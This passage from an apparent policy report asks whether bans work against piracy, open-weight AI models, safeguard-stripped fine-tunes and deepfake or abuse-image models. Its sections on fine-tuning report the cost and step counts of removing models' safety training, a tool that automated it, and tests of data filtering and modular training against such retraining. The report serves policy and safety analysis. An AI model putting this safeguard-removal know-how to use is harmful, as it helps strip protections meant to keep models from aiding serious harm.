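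Even the 2012 block may have done more than the estimates suggest. The heaviest users' monthly visits to The Pirate Bay fell from 231 to 12, while their visits to other torrent sites rose only from 80 to 103. But one visit can produce many downloads, and some users may have reached The Pirate Bay through copies of the site that the researchers did not count. A Dutch study of a similar block found no lasting fall in piracy.

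The study followed people for only three months after each wave. A longer follow-up would matter because new piracy sites keep appearing and a user has to learn a new one only once. The evidence for 2013 is weaker than for 2014 because it rests on ten groups. Under a stricter statistical test, there would also be an 8% chance of a result at least this strong if the blocks had no effect on paid streaming.

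TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* reports that the researchers' centre at Carnegie Mellon University receives money from the film industry's trade association, $1 million a year in recent years. Danaher replied that the centre guarantees the right to publish regardless of the results. The publication of the unfavourable 2012 result supports his claim.

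Other research suggests smaller benefits from blocking. Smith, Danaher and Telang, in *Website Blocking Revisited*, think that later blocks may achieve less because the remaining pirates are scattered across more sites or less willing to pay. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds* describes a separate study that found only a marginal rise in lawful television viewing.

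### Closing a site and threatening its users

Closing a site that stores pirated files should have a larger effect than blocking one that only links to them, because every link to those files stops working. In January 2012 American authorities shut down Megaupload, which held more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material. Brett Danaher and Michael Smith compared film sales in 12 countries, expecting the largest increase where Megaupload had been most popular. They estimated that the closure raised two studios' digital revenue by 6.5% to 8.5% over the following 18 weeks. Another team found that box office revenue rose for big films but fell for small ones, perhaps because piracy had been giving small films publicity.

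When German police closed Kino.to, which only linked to films stored elsewhere, lawful viewing did not increase. Users moved to other sites, and new linking sites appeared. This agrees with the British finding that cutting off a single route has little effect.

Sweden targeted users instead, with a law that from April 2009 let copyright owners ask a court to make internet providers identify people suspected of sharing files. Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang compared Sweden with Norway and Finland and found that internet traffic fell by about 16% in the first six months and music sales rose by 36%. Sales then returned to their old level, probably because people noticed that few cases reached court. Spammers responded to trials in much the same way, but the Swedish evidence is stronger because it includes a comparison with neighbouring countries.

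### When buying gets easier

Piracy may also have declined because lawful services became cheap and convenient. In the British data, even people who had never used the blocked sites visited paid streaming services about 14% more often after the 2014 blocks than before. That increase cannot be due to the blocks, and it is larger than the 7% to 12% increase that Danaher and colleagues attribute to them. Their method subtracts this general growth, so streaming's popularity alone can't explain their result. But a study that only compared Netflix visits before and after the blocks would have greatly overstated their effect.

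The law and the lawful service also depended on each other. Blocked users could turn to Netflix only once it was available, and it had opened in Britain just four months before the 2012 Pirate Bay block. That may be another reason the block led so few people to pay.

Streaming probably explains much of the decline in DVD copying. Someone who bought DVD X Copy in 2003 to watch films on a laptop would have little reason to buy it now, even if shops could sell it. By contrast, Nintendo doesn't sell Switch games for phones or ordinary computers. More than two years after it defeated the Yuzu emulator, volunteers were still running new emulator projects for people who wanted to play the games on those devices.

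### Research, repair and competition

Critics say section 1201 also stops work that has nothing to do with piracy. In 2001 the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten withdrew a talk on weaknesses in music-protection systems after a record industry group warned of legal action under the DMCA. The industry later said it had not intended to sue, and Felten presented the work that August, but the threat had delayed research unrelated to piracy.

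More recently, researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201 to bypass AI models' safeguards and study bias and other failures. The Copyright Office refused in October 2024. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes the Office's Suzy Wilson as saying the matter "simply is not within the scope of 1201". In the Office's view, the researchers' main problem was that AI companies could close their accounts, which an exemption would not prevent. The refusal is therefore weak evidence that section 1201 obstructs AI research.

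Repairers have a stronger complaint. Hospitals and independent technicians may break software locks to repair medical devices only under an exemption that they must defend every three years. In October, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) proposed renewing every current exemption except this one. Opponents had raised substantial objections, so supporters must submit new evidence and argue for it again. Kerwin, the lawyer for an association of independent equipment servicers, says the association took part in hearings on the same exemption in 2021.

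Even when a petition for an exemption succeeds, repairers have no lawful supplier of tools. In 2024 the government exempted repairs to commercial food equipment, including the ice-cream machines in fast-food restaurants. Restaurant owners may now bypass the locks on their machines, but few could write the software to do it, and nobody may sell it to them. The exemption therefore mostly helps people who can write their own tools, although the ban on tools is supposed to stop casual pirates while allowing lawful use.

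Some manufacturers have used section 1201 against competitors. The printer maker Lexmark sued Static Control over chips that let other companies' toner cartridges work in Lexmark machines. A court blocked sales of the chips in 2003, and an appeals court lifted the order 20 months later. Chamberlain, which makes garage-door openers, sued a rival over a universal remote control and lost. Both manufacturers failed, but a small company might have dropped its product before the appeal.

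Copyright owners reply that digital locks made new ways of selling possible. The Copyright Alliance's *Anti-Circumvention of Technological Protection Measures* argues that owners put their works online because access controls protect them, and that breaking those controls can cause the same harm as infringement even when it isn't infringement itself. The argument is plausible for streaming, where a subscriber who could easily save every film might cancel after a month. It is less convincing for downloads, because Apple has sold its music without copy protection since 2009 and the business survived.

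Supporters of the bans also have a reasonable answer to the complaint that banning tools blocks lawful uses. A program that unlocks a film for a teacher, who may have an exemption to show a clip in class, works equally well for someone who wants to put the whole film online. The seller cannot know how a buyer will use the program, and neither can anyone who later passes on a copy.

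## How do open-weight models differ from earlier copied software?

Bans on earlier software reduced use most when people needed more than a copy of the program. Booter operators needed servers and a way to take payments, and Tornado Cash users needed other users to hide among. Someone with PGP or DeCSS needed only a home computer. The largest open-weight models also require more than a copy, as booters did, because few people own a machine that can run them. Small models can run on a home computer, as PGP did.

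| Feature | PGP, DeCSS and Switch emulators | Largest open models, such as Kimi K3 | Fine-tune of a small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first copy | One programmer's or a small team's time | Thousands of chips and a large staff | Very little, once someone has published the original |
| Makers | Many for encryption, few for emulators | About eight for the main releases | More than a thousand |
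| File size | Small enough to print, in some cases | Terabytes | Gigabytes |
| Hardware to run it | Home computer | Data-centre server | Good laptop |
| Upkeep | Low, except for new games | None for the file, a lot for the server | Almost none |
| Obsolescence | Slow | Within months for businesses | Slow for a task it can already do |
| Reliance on hosts | For the download | For the download and usually for running it | For the download |

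### Storing a model and running it

A model's file size is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Developers commonly use two bytes per parameter, but they can compress the model by rounding each parameter to fit in one byte or half a byte, which loses some accuracy. The comparison below uses a model with 8 billion parameters, which runs on an ordinary laptop when compressed this way.

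| Bytes per parameter | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters) | Laptop model (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.6 terabytes | 16 gigabytes |
| One | 2.8 terabytes | 8 gigabytes |
| Half | 1.4 terabytes | 4 gigabytes |

K3 is 350 times as large in each case. According to Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, the published weights use four bits, or half a byte, each, so the real file is close to the smallest figure. It fits on one external hard drive, and a household with a one-gigabit connection could download it in a little over three hours. The size would put off casual users but would not stop anyone from keeping or sharing a copy.

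Running K3 is much harder. For each token (a word or part of one), the model uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, less than 4%. But the selection changes from token to token, so all of them have to be in fast memory for the model to answer at a normal speed. The model card lists a Dell data-centre server as compatible hardware.

An owner could leave the file on a laptop's drive and read the parameters from there. At 5 gigabytes a second, reading the 52 gigabytes needed for one token would take about ten seconds, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take nearly three hours. K3 also generates its reasoning before every answer, which would lengthen the wait. The delay would deter nearly all casual users, but not someone with a single important question.

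Governments can enforce the law against the owners of such hardware, most easily against the companies that run K3 themselves and sell access to it. But a cloud company that rents out a whole server does not usually see which model the customer loads.

### Few developers, many hosts

One programmer released PGP, but training a leading AI model costs so much that few organisations do it. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, lists the key open-weight releases since February 2023. They come from eight developers, five of them Chinese, two American and one French. A rule that bound all eight could stop most such releases. American law alone would bind only the two American developers, and all four 2026 releases on the list are Chinese.

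High costs may not keep the number this low. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* describes Moonshot as competing head-on with Anthropic and OpenAI using "far, far fewer resources".

Hosts matter more for these models than they did for PGP, because most people who use a large open model send their requests to a company that runs it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights. *The ATOM Report* (2026) points out that hosts may keep their own copies of the weights, so deleting K3 from Hugging Face would not necessarily stop them from running it. A government would have to order each host to stop offering the model.

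Moonshot itself uses hosts to enforce its terms. Lambert notes that K3's licence requires companies selling access to the model to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. Courts have tested few such conditions, and a licence is hard to enforce against someone who runs the model privately or in another country. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although their licence forbade it.

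### Upkeep and obsolescence

A service built on a weights file needs maintenance, even though the file itself does not. Mozilla reports a survey of 1,411 developers in which 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, and 24% named maintenance and updates. Open models also ended up in finished products 12 percentage points less often than private ones. Companies therefore have considerable difficulty using open models even where they are legal, and a ban would add to that difficulty.

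Open models also fall behind quickly. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, K3 overtook GLM-5.2 on release, when GLM-5.2 was only a month old. A business cut off from new versions would therefore soon want to switch models, unlike someone who needs help with one harmful task. An old model's knowledge of biological viruses keeps its value, while its knowledge of software flaws becomes less useful as defenders fix them.

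### How long a capability stays in the data centre

The distinction between large and small models matters less over time because small models keep catching up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics processor are a year or less behind the leading models of any kind. A rule enforced through data centres may therefore control a given capability for only about a year before people can run a model with that capability at home.

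Large open models lag the leading closed-weight models by less time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies, for each major open release, when a publicly available closed-weight model first matched its score on a combined benchmark index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. No open model had beaten it by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

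The gap between open and closed models has fluctuated, from 71 days for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for K3 in July 2026. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released, so open models may be further behind what the laboratories have. Overall scores also don't show differences between skills. Mozilla found that K3 matched or beat closed models at some programming tasks but trailed them in expert knowledge work.

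On 3 December, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the private leaders, 84 days further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If a ban on Chinese models forced an American company to switch from Kimi to Ergo, the company would lose about three months of progress by this measure. The loss would have been greater before Ergo's release on 1 December. The index does not show whether Ergo costs more to run.

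Running a model is also getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026), Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 in a year and about $6 in two. The decline is 75-fold a year just after a capability first appears and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

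The estimate covers the cost of using models, so it does not show that training costs have fallen as much. Its main example compares two private OpenAI models. The cost of scoring 75% on a science test fell 725-fold in under 18 months, from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. A private model can get cheaper to use without becoming easier to copy, but more efficient methods tend to reach open models too.

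Falling costs weaken a ban that depends on expensive hardware, but they can also strengthen a ban by making legal alternatives cheaper. A company that chose a Chinese model for its price would have less reason to resist a ban if an American model cost almost as little. But a cheap legal model that refuses dangerous requests is no substitute for someone who wants a model that will answer them.

### Why fine-tunes are harder to ban

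Removing safeguards takes little training, even compared with other fine-tuning, because the model already contains the knowledge and only has to be trained not to refuse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment to the parameters. In the paper's own experiments, a step used about 30,000 tokens. At that rate, 300 steps would use 9 million tokens, about one sixty-thousandth of the number the researchers used to train the original model.

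There are few published figures for the cost of removing a model's safety training. Researchers paid less than $0.20 to remove it from a private OpenAI model, but the cost would be far higher for a model the size of K3, which needs a data-centre server just to load. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that fine-tuning an open model to misbehave takes little expertise or money, and that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss without safeguards appeared after its release.

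Removing a model's safeguards costs so little that almost anyone can do it. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified at least 1,055 accounts on Hugging Face that had published a model after removing its safeguards, and 61% of them had published only one. After a free tool automated most of the work in November 2025, the average number of new models like these rose from about 89 a month to about 338. The number of accounts that had published one grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055 by early March 2026.

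Takedowns also achieve less against fine-tunes than against emulators. If every copy of a fine-tune disappeared, anyone who still had the original model could make an equivalent, sometimes in minutes, whereas replacing the emulator Yuzu would require writing a new one. A ban on fine-tunes therefore has to work against remaking as well as copying, unless it also covers the original model. Deepfake models, many of which are small fine-tunes, are the closest practical test.

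A legislator would also have to define which fine-tunes are forbidden. Fine-tunes receive about 21% of downloads on Hugging Face, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), and most are harmless. A host cannot tell from the file alone which ones will answer dangerous requests, so it would have to run and test them. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it for another purpose. A law that banned any fine-tune with weakened safeguards would make these users offenders. If the law instead depended on intent, hosts would have little to check. The drafters of the Convention on Cybercrime faced much the same problem with security-testing tools.

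Many makers currently solve this problem for the host by advertising what they have removed, because they want people to find their models. 10a Labs found most of the models through keyword searches. A ban would probably end the advertising, which would make the models harder for casual users to find and for researchers to count.

### How many altered models there are

Between January 2024 and early March 2026, 10a Labs found 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose makers had removed safeguards. Other users had compressed or repackaged these into 8,164 more copies, mostly to run on home computers. With merged models and a few data sets, the total was 12,360. That was less than 0.5% of the number of public model repositories on Hugging Face, which was 2,669,509 on 28 February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026). The count could have missed models that were not labelled as lacking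 safeguards.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), whose count ended a year earlier, found almost as many such models, 11,598 among more than 700,000. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. But its list includes GPT-J and other early models that never had safeguards to remove, so the two totals do not measure the same thing. Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% of the models as unsuitable for some audiences, and this warning does not remove a model from the site.

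Downloads were very uneven. The models in the earlier count were downloaded about 179 million times, an average of 15,461 each, and the ten most popular accounted for at least a seventh of the total. Automated and repeated downloads inflate these numbers.

10a Labs concludes that copies keep a model available whatever happens to the original. Copies do keep the model from disappearing, but the company's own data suggest that access is easier to restrict, because three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies. One of those accounts, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. Measuring whether other users replaced those copies would be a useful test of how much a takedown can achieve, but nobody has done this.

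Software developers' choices also suggest that convenience matters more than the number of models. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended a model without safeguards, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up at about the time Ollama, a service that installs a model with one command, was becoming easier to use, and before the automated tool appeared. Instructions for 43% of the applications mentioned Ollama, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face.

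Removing these models from an intermediary like Ollama would make them harder for many developers to get. It would matter much less to the maker of a fraud tool, who has to install the model only once and can then sell access to others.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers have tried to make safeguards that survive retraining, mostly by adding them after the main training. Some have reported safeguards that withstand thousands of steps of retraining, but *TamperBench* (2026) cites independent tests in which the best result was only several hundred. Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

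O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. A simple program flagged documents that contained at least two words from a list of biological terms. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded every flagged document, which removed between 8% and 9% of the total. In another version, they used a small AI model to check some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

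The filtered models did poorly on questions about weapons-related biology but about as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. When the researchers then trained them on the missing material, the models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards had withstood.

This is still a small attack, since 300 million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the original training text. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the real obstacle may be finding good training material. The set of biology and other test materials they drew on cost more than $200,000 to make, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get expert help.

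Filtering the training data would make the first dangerous fine-tune harder to produce, which would stop casual users and many determined ones. But one person who succeeded could supply everyone else, as with a leaked film, because both the training material and the retrained model are easy to copy.

A filtered model could still use dangerous facts if someone put them in the prompt or let it search for them. An additional safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the facts. Filtering also doesn't reliably prevent a model from using abusive language or being willing to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes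 filtering as more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

Hacking may be the hardest case, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering training data can separate the two. They also ask when a model can work out dangerous facts from harmless documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also describes dual-use knowledge as difficult to filter, but describes filtering as safer than the safeguards that developers add later.

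Some developers of biological models already filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. The makers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral proteins.

### Removable modules

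With filtering, a developer must either give up useful knowledge or pay for a second model that has it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe a cheaper option in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, which came from the Anthropic and AE Studio research that Amodei mentioned. They added a small module to a model for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, and steered most of what the model learned about that subject into its module. A developer could keep the complete model for trusted users and publish a version without the modules.

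With the modules removed, the model had about as little knowledge of the sensitive subjects as a filtered model and was about as hard to retrain on them. One training run could replace the five needed for separate filtered models. As model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and ordinary models' knowledge of the removed subjects also grew. This is encouraging because the most dangerous models are likely to be large, but K3 is 560 times larger than the largest model in the experiment.

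Modules had a clear advantage over filtering when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training text by subject, which let unlabelled sensitive material past the filter. The filtered models then predicted sensitive text as well as an ordinary model had after 85% of its training, while the modular model predicted it only as well as an ordinary model had after 60%. The 60% figure does not mean that the modular model knew most of the subject, because much of predicting any text depends on general knowledge of language.

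Roland and colleagues retrained their models on about half a million tokens, a much weaker test than the 300 million used in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect more retraining to recover some of the knowledge. They measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could help someone carry out an attack. They also did not test how the later training that turns a model into a chatbot would affect the separation, and they doubt that any method can cleanly separate skills that overlap heavily.

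Developers can use either method only during training, so neither can repair K3 or any other model that people have already downloaded. Outsiders also know little about how widely companies filter. By August 2025 several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had said precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

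## Have bans on deepfake and abuse-image models reduced their use?

The closest test so far of banning dangerous fine-tunes involves image models fine-tuned to make sexual pictures of real people or of children. Like the altered text models on Hugging Face, these models are cheap to remake and small enough to run on a home computer. Since 2024, prosecutors, legislators, payment companies and model-sharing sites have all acted against the trade. They have closed some sites and driven many models off the hub where most people found them, but there is no good evidence that fewer people now make such images. In the most detailed before-and-after study, activity on other sites rose. That study doesn't test a ban on models, because its data end in September 2025 and Britain did not ban the supply of such models until June 2026.

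### What each law covers

Britain has the broadest laws. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it will be a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply anything made for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence covers programs, electronic information and services, so it includes a model fine-tuned for that purpose. The offence was not yet in force in late August 2026.

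Another section of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* bans nudification tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Since 29 June 2026, anyone who makes or supplies one has faced up to three years in prison. Possessing a tool is not an offence, but creating a fake nude of an adult without consent is, and so is requesting one. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought both offences into force in February.

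An earlier proposal would have banned only tools "designed exclusively" for nudification. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, feared that makers of general image tools would escape the ban by saying that nudification was not a main feature. Under the final version, the test is what a reasonable person would think the tool was for, as Hanson and Levitt (2026) explained to Parliament in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*. Suppliers have a defence if they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent images from being made without consent, but the act does not define those steps. A company running a service can check every request, but someone who publishes a model can take precautions only before release. A host commits no offence if it did not know what a file was and removes it promptly on finding out.

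The American Take It Down Act made it a crime in May 2025 to knowingly publish a real or synthetic intimate image without consent, according to IAPP's *Take It Down Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*. Platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request since 19 May 2026, when the FTC (2026) began enforcing that duty. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) reports that the agency has threatened a dozen nudification sites with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. But the removal duty covers only images that victims report, so a site could comply and still sell new ones.

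| Law | Status in 2026 | Model | Service | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK offence on child abuse image generators | Passed, but not in force in late August | Making, supplying and possessing | Yes | Already illegal under older laws |
| UK offence on nudification tools | In force since 29 June | Making and supplying | Yes | No |
| UK offences on fake intimate images of adults | In force since 6 February | No | No | Creating or requesting |
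| US Take It Down Act | Fully in force since 19 May | No | Only as a host of images | Publishing |

Almost every American state also has criminal rules on deepfakes. California punishes people who make or share sexual deepfakes, and since January 2026 it has also let victims sue suppliers and other companies that knowingly help to run a site for making them.

### How many models there were

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) give the best count of deepfake models from before the main bans. They collected the public records of every model whose maker had tagged it as depicting a celebrity on Civitai, the most popular site for sharing image models. By December 2024 there were 34,439 such models, with 14.9 million downloads. The first had appeared two years earlier, and by the end users were adding almost 2,400 a month.

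The researchers also labelled 15,349 models on Civitai and Hugging Face by hand. Roughly 2,080 depicted identifiable people, and 96% of those depicted women. Some of the "celebrities" on Civitai would ordinarily be considered private individuals, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Not all of these models were for making sexual images. About one in seven of the celebrity models had a tag suggesting that use, but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so makers had a reason to hide it. Download counts also don't measure how many images people made, because one model can produce any number of them.

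The 100 most popular models accounted for only about 10% of downloads, so removing them would have left most use unaffected. Uploads were somewhat more concentrated. One account had uploaded 975 models, but about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared just one.

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) ran a broader search, looking across eight hubs for image models whose makers advertised a use that at least one major hub prohibits or restricts. They sorted the results with an AI model, which agreed with human reviewers about 90% of the time. They found 23,947 models up to the end of May 2026, counting versions and copies separately. Most were for pornography or for copying protected characters, much of which is legal or a matter for civil courts. Only 935 were for depicting real people, and 1,105 involved minors in sexual contexts, a category that is not limited to realistic images.

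The two counts of models of real people, first more than 34,000 and then 935, can't be used to measure change after the bans because the studies selected models differently. The Oxford researchers counted every model with a certain tag, while Wang and colleagues counted only those that their keyword searches returned and their classifier was most confident about.

Wang and colleagues also tested what the fine-tunes add. They gave 34 harmful prompts to 170 of the fine-tunes and 18 of the general models they were built from, and had another AI model score the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. On the kind of content the fine-tunes were made for, they averaged 3.42 and the general models averaged 3.07. A ban that removed every fine-tune would therefore leave people with models nearly as capable of producing much of this material. Deepfakes of private individuals are probably an exception,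 because a general model has not learned what those people look like, but the test did not measure likeness.

### Counts of abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images and gets them removed, counts the output of such models. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Videos rose far faster, from 13 to 3,440, according to the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026). If both sets of figures use the same definitions, still images fell by about a third, but the IWF (2026) later found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

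These counts include only what analysts found and recognised, so they depend on where the analysts looked. They may also be too low, because AI images have become harder to tell from photographs. Reports from children avoid part of this problem. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* says 420 reports to a British removal service in the first half of 2026 involved sexual images of the child that the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may have come from ordinary editing software, and reports may have risen partly because more children had heard of the service.

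The figures do not show the problem shrinking. They also cannot show whether the British ban on abuse-image generators works, because the ban was not in force during any of the periods they cover.

### After MrDeepfakes closed

MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down on 5 May 2025 after a company it depended on cut off service. A week earlier, the House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which the president had already indicated he supported. Nobody has confirmed that the vote prompted the company to withdraw, though some press reports linked the vote to the shutdown.

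Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the vote and the closure as a single event and studied three other large forums from November 2024 to September 2025. For each forum, they combined several of the other pornography sections into a comparison group whose activity had closely tracked the deepfake section's before the vote. They then measured how much activity in the two differed afterward.

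On the first forum, the deepfake section received an average of 737 more posts a week than the comparison predicted, and had 111 more newly active contributors. On the second, the section for AI-generated images received 103 more posts a week, while two related sections showed no significant change. The third forum's section, where people mostly ask others to make fakes, received about 3,300 more. Many of those requests described the target as a girlfriend, wife, colleague or classmate.

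The results make it very unlikely that deepfake activity on these forums fell, but they are weaker evidence that the vote and the closure caused the rise. On the first forum, activity began to rise relative to the comparison in mid-March, six weeks before the vote, around the time that British rules on illegal content were taking effect. The third forum was offline for 11 days in April, which makes the comparison less reliable. AI image tools were also improving throughout the period. Better tools would increase activity in deepfake sections but not in sections for ordinary pornography, and this growth would look like an effect of the vote and the closure.

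Users who moved from MrDeepfakes probably explain only a small part of the increase. An earlier study counted 48,734 posts on the site, or roughly 130 a week if they are spread over its seven years. The first forum alone gained more than five times that. MrDeepfakes may have been busier towards the end, but most of the rise would probably have happened anyway.

The study counted only people who post, but most visitors to such sites just look. Hawkins and colleagues cite up to 17 million hits a month for one popular deepfake site. If many casual viewers of MrDeepfakes did not bother to find another site, viewing could have fallen even as posting rose elsewhere. When Britain blocked dozens of piracy sites at once, many visitors gave up. But closing one deepfake site may be more like blocking The Pirate Bay alone, which sent people to alternatives they already knew. MrDeepfakes opened a week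 after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that any of the three forums was removing deepfakes. The FTC did not begin enforcing the removal duty until almost eight months after their data ended. They tested the combined effect of the prospect of a law and the loss of one site.

### Civitai's rules and the copies

Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, a large batch of its models appeared on an archive with no published rules. This was closer to a backup than to a migration, which is what Wang and colleagues call it. The number of new models of the kinds they studied hardly changed on Civitai, from 451 in April to 446 in May, so makers had not left. Fans of the Yuzu emulator had also backed up its code on other hosts before the first large takedown.

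The more important change came in May 2025, when Civitai banned all models made to depict real people. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) attributes this to new regulations and pressure from payment processors. Spammers' shops were also vulnerable to losing card payments, but most had no other business to protect. Civitai had a large legitimate business, which gave it a stronger reason to comply. Even so, mainstream payment firms withdrew, and the site turned to cryptocurrency.

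The ban applied to the largest known collection of deepfake models. According to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), investigators later found about 5,000 of them on another hub, roughly a seventh of the number the Oxford researchers had counted on Civitai. If those were most of the models that reappeared publicly, the ban greatly reduced the number a casual user could find. But others may be circulating in private groups, and the ban did not remove copies people had already downloaded.

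It is not known whether use of these models has fallen. A before-and-after study would need to compare downloads of real-person models across all hubs, and none of these counts does that. *Video Deepfake Abuse* reports that a search of Civitai and another hub in May 2026 still returned over 29,000 suspicious models. However, several of the search terms were everyday words, so many of the results may be harmless.

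Archives weaken any single hub's ban. Wang and colleagues found that about 12% of the models in their count were still available through the archive after the original site had banned them. The archive mostly keeps links, and many of the files are hosted on a mainstream hub that has rules. The researchers traced 3,820 archived files to 424 accounts on that hub, so it could remove a large share by closing a few hundred accounts. It would first have to find them, which is harder because 80% of the collections had no description or an empty one. Comparing files with ones already banned would catch exact copies but not retrained models.

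### Nudification sites and apps

Many people who make fake nudes never run a model themselves. They upload a photograph to a website or app that generates the image. Like booters, which carry out denial-of-service attacks for hire, these services need servers, payments and a steady supply of new customers.

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites, which had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. The suit relied on existing laws against unfair business practices and intimate image abuse. By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or stopped serving California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000. Access to those sites fell, at least for Californians, but these figures don't show how many customers moved to other sites.

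Many other nudification sites were operating. The publication Indicator estimated that 85 sites drew an average of 18.5 million visitors a month in the first half of 2025. This figure can't be compared with the earlier one to measure a decline, because the earlier one counts visits rather than visitors and covers different sites.

App stores can remove nudification apps. This stops people from finding them in the store, as it did with the Switch emulator Eden, but anyone who has already installed an app may be able to keep using it. The number of apps removed is also a poor measure of the effect on use unless someone counts the replacements and their users.

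General-purpose AI services can replace specialised ones. *Grok, Nudification and Addressing Online Harms to Women and Girls* (Herdale, 2026) describes how, in early 2026, people used Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, to undress women and girls in photographs. No ban on fine-tunes would have prevented that, but the company that controlled Grok could restrict it for every user at once.

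### The law's part and the companies' part

Companies restricted deepfake models before any of these laws applied to the models, and their rules made some difference. When Hawkins and colleagues counted these models, Hugging Face prohibited content depicting people without their consent, while Civitai prohibited only sexual depictions. Models of identifiable people made up about 4% of the image models examined on Hugging Face and 18% of those on Civitai. Part of the gap must come from the sites' different users, since Civitai caters to people who make pictures. Hugging Face had almost 200 such models despite its rule, apparently because it mostly waited for complaints.

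Rules worked better where a site enforced them before publishing a model. Civitai said it had blocked about 400 attempts to upload models for making child abuse images and was removing another five to ten a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for realistic images of minors. Criminal law is partly responsible, because few legitimate businesses would risk being associated with such material.

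For adults, the two influences are harder to separate. Civitai banned models of real people in the same month that the Take It Down Act was signed, although the act does not apply to models. Payment firms may have feared the new law, or simply bad publicity. Either way, they put pressure on Civitai through a private contract, and the site could have reversed its ban if they had changed their minds.

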